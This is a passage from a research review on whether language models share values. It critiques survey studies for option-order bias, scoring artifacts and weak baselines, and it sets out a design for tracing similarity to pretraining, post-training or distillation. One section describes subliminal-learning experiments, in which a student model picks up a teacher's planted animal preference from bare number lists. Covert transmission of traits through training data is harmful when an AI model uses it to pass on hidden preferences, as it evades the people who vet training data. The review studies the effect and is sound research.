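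This explanation would predict the match of 0.99 between the average model and the average person, but we would also expect that match if the models had learned typical human priorities. A researcher could separate the explanations by asking independent raters to judge the quality of each action, then repeating the survey with options they rated equally good. In the study, four models showed no systematic preference for actions written by GPT-4o or by Qwen. This makes it unlikely that models favoured one writer's style, but both writers could still have produced better advice for the same values.

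Option order is a smaller concern. The paper describes shuffling the questionnaire items for the models but not the four actions. If each value appears equally often under each letter, a preference for the letter A would flatten a model's profile without changing the order of the values, so it would hardly affect the correlation. It could create false agreement only if some values appeared under A more often than others.

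The low correlation between the two tests is a problem for any general claim that the models share values. The models have one common profile on the advice questions and a rather different one on the questionnaire. Unreliable answers can't explain the difference, because each test gave stable results when repeated with changes. But the exact figure of 0.32 deserves little weight. It comes from only ten values, and averaging over the ten models adds little information because their profiles are nearly the same. If the values were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.39 to 0.79.

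*Knowing But Not Doing* interprets the low correlation as a gap between the values that models declare and those they act on. But in both tests, the models picked from listed options rather than carrying out actions. The questionnaire also describes people in general terms, while the advice questions describe particular problems. In STONIC, where models rated and chose between the same ready-made responses, the value profiles from ratings and choices had a median rank correlation of 0.73. STONIC used different models and scoring, but its result suggests that much of the gap in *Knowing But Not Doing* comes from what the questions were about.

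### A common core among 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) gave 23 closed and 83 open models 242 items from the World Values Survey. Each item appeared in 625 background situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. The study converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on Schwartz's ten values. It concluded that advanced models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range, while smaller open models are more scattered.

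The idea of a narrow core combines three findings. A model's answers may vary little between situations, its average may be far from the human average, and different models may be close to one another. Only the third is about values that models share, but most of the published figures are about the first two. For example, the paper reports that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people in any country. This result compares one model's answers in different situations with the answers of different people. A single person answering 625 versions of a survey might also vary less than the people in a country do.

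The paper's main table allows a more direct check. It assigns each model to the nearest of five groups of human respondents. Only the three groups below have any models assigned to them.

| Models in the table | High in stimulation, power and self-direction | High in power, low in stimulation | Low on all ten values | Chance that two models share a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
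| Other models listed as closed (6) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Open models (10) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 40% |

The paper states that the closed models cluster almost uniformly around the first group. Nine of the 12 are in that group, but six of those nine come from OpenAI. Among the other closed models, two chosen at random are no more likely to share a group than two open models. Related models also raise the chance that two open models share a group, since four of the five versions of Qwen are in the same one. The labels "closed" and "open" are uncertain too, because the table lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek as closed, while *Knowing But Not Doing* lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 as open. The open models in the table have at most 14 billion parameters, so any difference between open and closed models could come from size.

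The reported distances also conflict with a narrow core. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is 1.505 from the human average, and the Chinese model Doubao 1.5's is 0.536 from it, so the two models are at least 0.969 apart, even if they differ from humans in the same direction. The largest distance between two countries in the study is 0.484. These two closed models are therefore at least twice as far apart as any two countries, if the paper measured both distances on the same ten scores, as its definitions indicate. The closed models' distances from the human average range from 0.536 to 1.505, compared with 0.410 to 1.146 for the open models.

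The impression of a tight core comes from UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into a two-dimensional map. It is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort longer distances. The researchers built the map from human answers and then placed the models on it. Models far from all the human respondents, but in somewhat different directions, could land on the same edge of the map because they have the same nearest human neighbours, which would create false agreement. A table of the original ten-dimensional distances between every pair of models would show whether this happened.

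Some of the value scores may also be based on very few questions. In a later experiment in the same paper, every reported shift in stimulation is a multiple of 0.125, the step size that averaging two five-point items would produce, whereas the shifts in universalism are much finer. Stimulation ranked highest for nine of the 12 closed models, so the apparent core could depend heavily on how models answer a couple of items. Five language models helped decide which items measure which values, and an error in that step would affect every model's profile in the same way.

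The findings of *Do LLMs Have Values?* also differ from those of *Knowing But Not Doing*, although some of the same models appear in both studies. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the models gave high scores to self-direction, universalism and benevolence and low scores to achievement on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, GPT-4o's top three values were stimulation, universalism and achievement. Both studies found that models resemble one another, but they found different shared values. This could happen if each set of questions produces its own pattern of answers from most models.

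The background situations may have widened the gap between models and people. Survey respondents answered as themselves, without first reading about economic pressure or social norms. The paper shows that such situations change models' scores. It also reports that a shift in average scores accounts for about 91.9% of the squared gap between models and people, and part of that shift could come from the situations. Using so many situations does make it less likely that a single odd prompt produced the results. The full prompts and scoring procedure are in the supplementary material, where a reader would need to check the order of the answer scales and the treatment of refusals.

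### Likeness in free writing

Some evidence suggests that models also resemble one another in free writing, though it concerns tone more than values. If the likeness appeared only when models chose from lists, the format would be the likely cause. In an experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the five contexts. The researchers scored the texts for six basic emotions and five personality traits. The median absolute difference between the models' scores was only 0.3 percentage points. The order of the models changed somewhat between contexts (Kendall's W averaged 0.66, where random rankings in five contexts would average 0.2), but these changes mean little when the scores are so close.

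The experiment found close similarity in a format without answer options, so option order and labels could not have caused it. But two essays can have the same tone and reach opposite conclusions. The scoring method might also give similar results for most essays on a topic, whoever wrote them. Scoring essays by different people on the same topics would provide a baseline.

Zhang and colleagues found that ten models shifted towards the same values when answering concrete questions. This finding is more relevant, though the models' shared judge may have produced part of the shift.

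Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's forced choices predict its free answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, this would be far above chance, so the utilities do predict some free answers. But the rate was only 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and naming a painting doesn't show that a model would act on that preference.

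Whether agreement between models survives the move to free text depends on whether they change their answers on the same questions. Suppose that two models match on 90% of forced choices between two sides, and that each reverses itself on 30% of the questions in free text. If the reversals are independent, the models will match on about 56% of the free answers:

$$0.9\,(0.7^2+0.3^2) + 0.1\,(2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3) \approx 0.56$$

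If both models reverse their answers to the same questions, they will still match on 90%. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models' reversals went from agreement to disagreement, and the five models in the country test also moved in the same direction when the context changed. These results make it plausible that models remain quite similar in free text, even when individual models are inconsistent between formats. A low correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its essays therefore does not show that models disagree with each other in their essays.

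### How far each claim holds

The three claims have different weaknesses, and better controls for option order would do little to address any of them. In the table, a doubt is "demonstrated" if it follows from published results and "possible" if it is an explanation that the study has not ruled out.

| Claim | What the evidence supports | Demonstrated doubts | Possible doubts | Test that would help most |
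|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences converge as models become more capable (Mazeika and colleagues) | Capable models rank a wide range of outcomes similarly | In later models, fine rankings and trade-offs change with the task | Obvious outcomes, rising reliability or a shared habit of giving answers that look good may account for much of the trend | Repeat the comparison within groups of contested outcomes, correct it for reliability, and give each model a different wording |
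| Ten models have nearly identical value profiles (*Knowing But Not Doing*) | The models choose each value about equally often on one large set of advice questions | The questionnaire gives a different profile, and the shorter test makes people look more varied | The best advice may happen to represent the same values, and the models may often differ on individual questions | Compare answers question by question, using options that raters consider equally good |
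| Models share a narrow core of values (*Do LLMs Have Values?*) | Many models are far from the human average on this scoring, and OpenAI's models resemble one another | Some closed models are further apart than any two countries, and OpenAI's models account for most of the apparent cluster | The map, a few influential items or the background situations may exaggerate the core | Publish the distance between every pair of models, with and without the background situations |

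The first claim is the best supported, provided it refers to a broad ranking of outcomes. The second is convincing for that set of advice questions but should not be extended to values in general. The third is the weakest, because the paper's own figures show large differences among the models that supposedly form the core.

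## Attributing similarity to pretraining, post-training or distillation

Two models may still agree after a researcher has balanced the options, varied the wording and compared the result with a fair baseline. An attribution study then tries to identify which stage of training made them similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspected pretraining on overlapping data but did not test this. To test it, a researcher has to compare models before and after a stage of training. This comparison is difficult because training changes how well a model can take a survey as well as what it favours.

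### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Which models should agree | When the agreement should appear | How an artifact can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on overlapping text | Base models from different developers | Before any post-training | Base models that mostly guess have similar answer distributions |
| Similar post-training | Models that learned from similar instructions or preferences, even if their base models differ | During post-training | Models learn to follow the answer format, so more of their answers depend on the content |
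| Distillation | A student model and its teacher, more than either agrees with other models of similar ability | After the student trains on the teacher's outputs | The student copies the teacher's habit of picking a letter or declining |

All three causes are compatible with agreement on questions that nearly everyone answers alike, so only contested questions can tell them apart.

The causes overlap. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers is both post-training and distillation. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot output, so a model can pick up another model's phrasing during pretraining without either developer intending it.

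### How learning the format can raise agreement

Suppose two models take a survey with two options per question. They agree 80% of the time when both answer on content, and 50% of the time otherwise. If they answer on content on shares $c_1$ and $c_2$ of the questions, independently of each other, their measured agreement is

$$0.8\,c_1c_2 + 0.5\,(1-c_1c_2) = 0.5 + 0.3\,c_1c_2$$

If each base model answers based on content 40% of the time, both do so on only 16% of the questions, and agreement is about 55%. If post-training teaches both models to answer based on content every time, agreement rises to 80%. Their values have not changed, because the format had hidden real agreement between the base models, but a researcher could easily conclude that post-training made them converge.

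The same problem affects comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. Even if post-training changed none of the model's values, the two versions would match on only 70% of questions (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and the mismatches on the other 30% would look like changes in values.

The opposite error is also possible. The 50% figure assumes that the models' guesses are unrelated. If both models see the options in the same order and pick A whenever they ignore the content, the base models in the example agree on about 73% of questions instead of 55%. If they answer based on content only 20% of the time, they agree on about 83%. Learning the format would then lower their agreement to 80%, and post-training would appear to have made them slightly less similar.

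A researcher who knows $c_1$ and $c_2$, and knows that the guesses are unrelated, can recover the underlying agreement by subtracting 0.5 from the measured figure, dividing by $c_1c_2$ and adding 0.5. This is of little use with weak base models, because dividing by a $c_1c_2$ of 0.16 makes the margin of error more than six times as large. A margin of 5 points from 400 questions becomes about 30 points.

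### Base models that cannot take the survey

In STONIC, Chetvergov and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the same three tasks. The table shows how many configurations produced usable output for at least 80% of requests.

| Task | Base (of 15) | Post-trained (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one response | 0 | 14 |
| Choosing between two responses | 4 | 15 |
| Free answer | 14 | 20 |

The free-answer row overstates how well the base models did, because any text that was not empty counted as usable.

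STONIC's main test was whether a model chooses the response it had rated higher. Ten of the 35 configurations passed, all of them post-trained. But 18 configurations, including 14 of the 15 base models, had too little usable data for the test, so the result doesn't show that base models lack consistent values.

Granite 3.3 8B was the only base model with enough data. It chose the higher-rated response about 58% of the time, compared with 73% for its post-trained version. But it gave usable ratings for only 33% of requests and usable choices for 54%, while the post-trained version answered almost everything. Post-training may have made the model's preferences more consistent, or it may only have taught the model to answer in the requested format. Chetvergov and colleagues compared 13 matched pairs of base and post-trained models on five outcomes. None of the differences was significant after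 correction for multiple tests, and they do not claim that post-training changed the models' values.

Post-training changed some models' option bias. The base version of Granite 3.3 8B leaned away from option A by 14 percentage points, and the post-trained version leaned towards it by 11. Qwen2.5 14B leaned away from A by 11 points before post-training and by less than 2 afterwards. In a survey that presents the options in only one order, either change would alter the model's measured agreement with other models.

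The four base models that could make choices were all versions of Qwen. They returned nearly every choice in the required form but almost no usable ratings. They may have been trained on lettered questions, since the developers of an earlier Qwen model included instruction data in pretraining (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). That paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studies how such training distorts comparisons between models.

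Researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of math problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

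Two further experiments support practice as the explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, which recreated the gap, and then gave all of them the same practice, which removed it. The second used two tests that normally score a model by the probability it assigns to each written answer, without showing a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage on these tests until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options.

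These tests have right answers, so they show how practice affects accuracy, not how it affects measured values. But the same problem should arise in a value survey, because a model that can't match an answer letter to its option can't report a preference by letter. The experiments also show that base models are not a uniform starting point, since one developer's may have already practised the format while another's may first see it in the survey.

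### Evidence for pretraining

Santurkar and colleagues found that base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs resembled the same groups of Americans. They suggested that this might be because the models had all trained on snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar pools of writers. Pretraining on overlapping text does predict this resemblance, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, using census questions and opinion polls, that it can also arise simply because models choose each answer option about equally often. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of a common cause in pretraining.

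Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, attribute a different similarity to pretraining. They had 16 leading models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of trained human raters. They then calculated how far each rating was from a measure of what the teacher's pupils had learned, and how much different sources contributed to the variation in these errors. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15%. The models shared much of the rest, and Hardy and Kim suggest that common pretraining was responsible.

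The analysis measures alignment by how models order the lessons, so a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't affect the match. But a small contribution from the choice of model shows only that the models err in similar ways. The cause could be shared pretraining, shared post-training or shared features of the task. For example, the human raters watched videos of the lessons, while the models had only transcripts. Lacking the same information could make the models' ratings resemble one another more than the human raters' do, whatever text the models had trained on.

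### Evidence for post-training

Santurkar and colleagues also compared base models with models trained on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's preference-trained models gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than base models did. The table gives agreement scores for some of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI post-trained (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 post-trained (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
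|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's post-trained model agreed less with every group in the table than the base model did. Liberals became its closest political group because its agreement with them fell the least. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so preference training does not always cause this shift.

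One possible reason for the general fall is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Such concentration can change which group a model agrees with most, even when its preferred answer stays the same. Suppose 55% of moderates and 80% of liberals answer "yes" to a question. A base model that gives "yes" a probability of 52% has an agreement of 0.97 with moderates and 0.72 with liberals. If post-training raises that probability to 99%, agreement falls to 0.56 with moderates and rises to 0.81 with liberals.

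Greater certainty could therefore explain why OpenAI's model moved away from moderates. It doesn't explain why the model ended up closest to liberals rather than conservatives, because that also depends on which answers it favors.

Another explanation, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest but do not demonstrate, is that the shift "could be an artifact of systematic biases", such as the A-bias they had measured. Santurkar and colleagues report repeating their analyses with the options in different orders, which makes a simple preference for A less likely to be the explanation. In addition, three large post-trained Llama models did not follow Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' pattern before the answers were adjusted for order and label effects.

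Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models resembled the workers OpenAI said it had hired to judge answers for an earlier model. They caution that OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models, so the match does not show that the workers' opinions caused the shift. OpenAI's preference training probably changed the models' answers, but this comparison can't show how much of the change was in content.

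### Following values through training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, give a more direct test. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) surveyed checkpoints from the post-training of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five free-text answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or was neutral.

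The researchers first fine-tuned the models separately on two datasets of instructions with example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

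These changes matched the content of the training data. Of the relevant examples sampled from each dataset, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics. The same base model developed different stances when trained on different data, while Llama and Qwen models became more alike in their neutrality when trained on the same conversations. This is good evidence that post-training can make unrelated models more similar.

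Preference training on two common public datasets had much less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the values set by the first stage. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers with opposite stances and rewarded support for immigration, training with direct preference optimisation raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support by 53 points. Training with proximal policy optimisation left support almost unchanged because this method penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

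The conclusion that ordinary preference data changes little is too strong for some topics. On climate change, training on one of the public datasets raised support by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. Both changes exceed the 15-point effect of Alpaca on immigration, though the topics differ. Commercial developers' preference data may also contain sharper disagreements than the public datasets.

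The free-text format avoids option bias, but the scoring has a weakness for base models. GPT-4o had to label every reply as support, neutral or oppose, with no category for replies that failed to address the question. If it counted such replies as neutral, some of the apparent movement away from neutrality during training would only show that the model had learned to answer. This can't explain the WildChat result, where neutrality rose. That rise may reflect a refusal pattern learned from GPT-3.5, as Bhatia and colleagues suggest.

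Studies of pretraining checkpoints have a similar problem with timing. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested when a model could use the same kinds of facts in different tasks.

| Task | Training step at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| Completing a text or filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | 99,000 |
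| Answering a negated multiple-choice question | 868,000 |
| Verifying a statement | Only in a late stage of pretraining |

If values behave like facts here, a multiple-choice survey would detect a value later than the model learned it, and a survey of rated statements might miss it for most of pretraining. Two models that learned the same value at the same time could also appear to learn it at different times because one learned the survey format sooner.

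### What a student can inherit from its teacher

Distillation should make a student resemble its teacher in ways that other models don't. A student can reportedly even acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. The researcher then removes everything except numbers and trains a student on the lists. The student sometimes begins to name the cat as its favourite animal.

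Nief and colleagues repeated this with several animals and open models. They trained most students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's existing weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. The rank sets how complex the correction can be. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank that differed between animals, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It appeared in a Qwen and a Gemma model but not in Llama 3.1.

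The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Before training, the Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named it 50.4% of the time under the same prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

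These results make hidden signals an unlikely explanation for broad agreement between rival developers' models. However, the experiments tested a few harmless preferences in small models, and the original study also reported the effect in OpenAI models trained through a service that does not disclose its method. If such an effect occurred, whether a survey detected it could depend on the system prompt, so two models might agree in a survey but not in use, or the reverse.

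In ordinary distillation, the teacher's answers can express its opinions directly, without hidden signals, and can also contain its survey habits. Suppose a teacher answers 60 of 100 two-option questions based on content and picks A on the other 40 whatever the options say. A student learns to pick A on the same 40 but has unrelated preferences on the rest. If each question is asked in only one order, the two agree on about 70 questions (40 plus half of 60), whereas the teacher and an unrelated model would agree on about 50. If the researcher asks each question in both orders and counts only stable choices, the teacher and student agree on about half of the remaining 60. The extra 20 points of agreement in the single-order test are evidence of lineage, meaning that one model learned from the other or both learned from the same source, but not of shared values.

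A shared habit is stronger evidence of lineage when the habit is rare. Many models favor option A in multiple-choice questions, so sharing that preference is weak evidence. A distinctive refusal phrase can be much stronger evidence. If 90% of models trained on a teacher's outputs use the phrase and only 5% of other models do, finding it multiplies the odds that a model was trained on those outputs by 18. The link may still be indirect, since both models could have learned the phrase from the same public dataset or from web pages that quote the teacher.

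In *Value Drifts*, models acquired neutrality from GPT-3.5's conversations, which is consistent with this kind of inheritance. However, a shared habit of refusing doesn't mean that models hold the same position.

The absence of a shared answering habit is also weak evidence against distillation. A student trained only on its teacher's essays could acquire the teacher's opinions without training on any of its multiple-choice answers. The two models might then have different option biases, which would make their opinions falsely appear to differ in a multiple-choice survey. Later training can also remove an inherited bias, as the reversal in Granite 3.3 8B suggests.

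To test whether distillation passes on values, a researcher can train copies of one base model on outputs from two teachers that disagree. If each student agrees with its own teacher on contested questions, and its choices stay the same when the order and wording change, the teachers' data caused the difference. The researcher should test the students on topics left out of the training data to see whether they learned a general value or only particular answers.

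### A design for an attribution study

The design below compares training stages and checks whether the models can answer the survey at each one. The numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Choose at least four model families from different developers, each with a base model and a post-trained version made from it. Include intermediate checkpoints where developers publish them, and note which developers mixed instruction data into pretraining. When a commercial developer releases no base model, outsiders can describe how similar its model is to others but can't run this comparison.

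2. If the budget allows, fine-tune two base models on each of two instruction datasets. Suppose the resulting models agree as follows:

| Pair of models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Different base, different instructions | 60% |
| Same base, different instructions | 65% |
| Different base, same instructions | 82% |

In this example, sharing a base model raises agreement between two models by 5 points, and sharing instructions raises it by 22. Bhatia and colleagues trained a set of models suitable for this comparison, but they report stances by topic instead of agreement between pairs of models.

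3. Use one format that both base and post-trained models can follow. One possibility is to compare the probabilities of full written answers, without listing options or letters. Use the same plain text for both versions of each model, and repeat the test with paraphrased answers, because common phrases and short answers tend to have higher probabilities. Collect free text on a subsample, with a scoring category for replies that don't address the question.

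4. If the survey needs lettered options, first give every model the same practice on factual questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. Run the survey before and after the practice. This step adapts Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's method, and the practice may itself make the models more alike, for example by teaching them all to give more certain answers.

5. At every stage, report the valid-answer rate, the lean towards A, each kind of refusal, the reliability of the scores and the share of questions on which the same content wins in both orders. If that last share is $s$, the share of answers based on content lies roughly between $2s-1$, if the model otherwise guesses at random, and $s$, if it otherwise repeats one letter. With $s = 0.7$, the range is 0.4 to 0.7. When the product of two models' lower estimates is below about 0.5, the survey can say little about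 their underlying agreement.

6. Include unrelated models as controls. For distillation, these should have similar size, ability and release date to the student but no known link to the teacher. For pretraining, good controls are hard to find, because most large models have read much of the same web. Models trained mainly on text in different languages, or on small collections that do not overlap, are the closest substitute.

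7. Compare the change in agreement between stages with the change in the artifact measures, using the table below.

| Result on contested questions | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Base models agree more than the controls do, and post-training changes this little | Overlapping pretraining |
| Agreement rises together with the share of answers based on content | The models learned the format, and any change in values is unknown |
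| Agreement rises while the artifact measures stay level | Post-training moved the models closer together |
| Students side with whichever teacher supplied their data | Distillation passed on values |
| A student matches its teacher only in its letters or refusals | Shared lineage, with no evidence of shared values |
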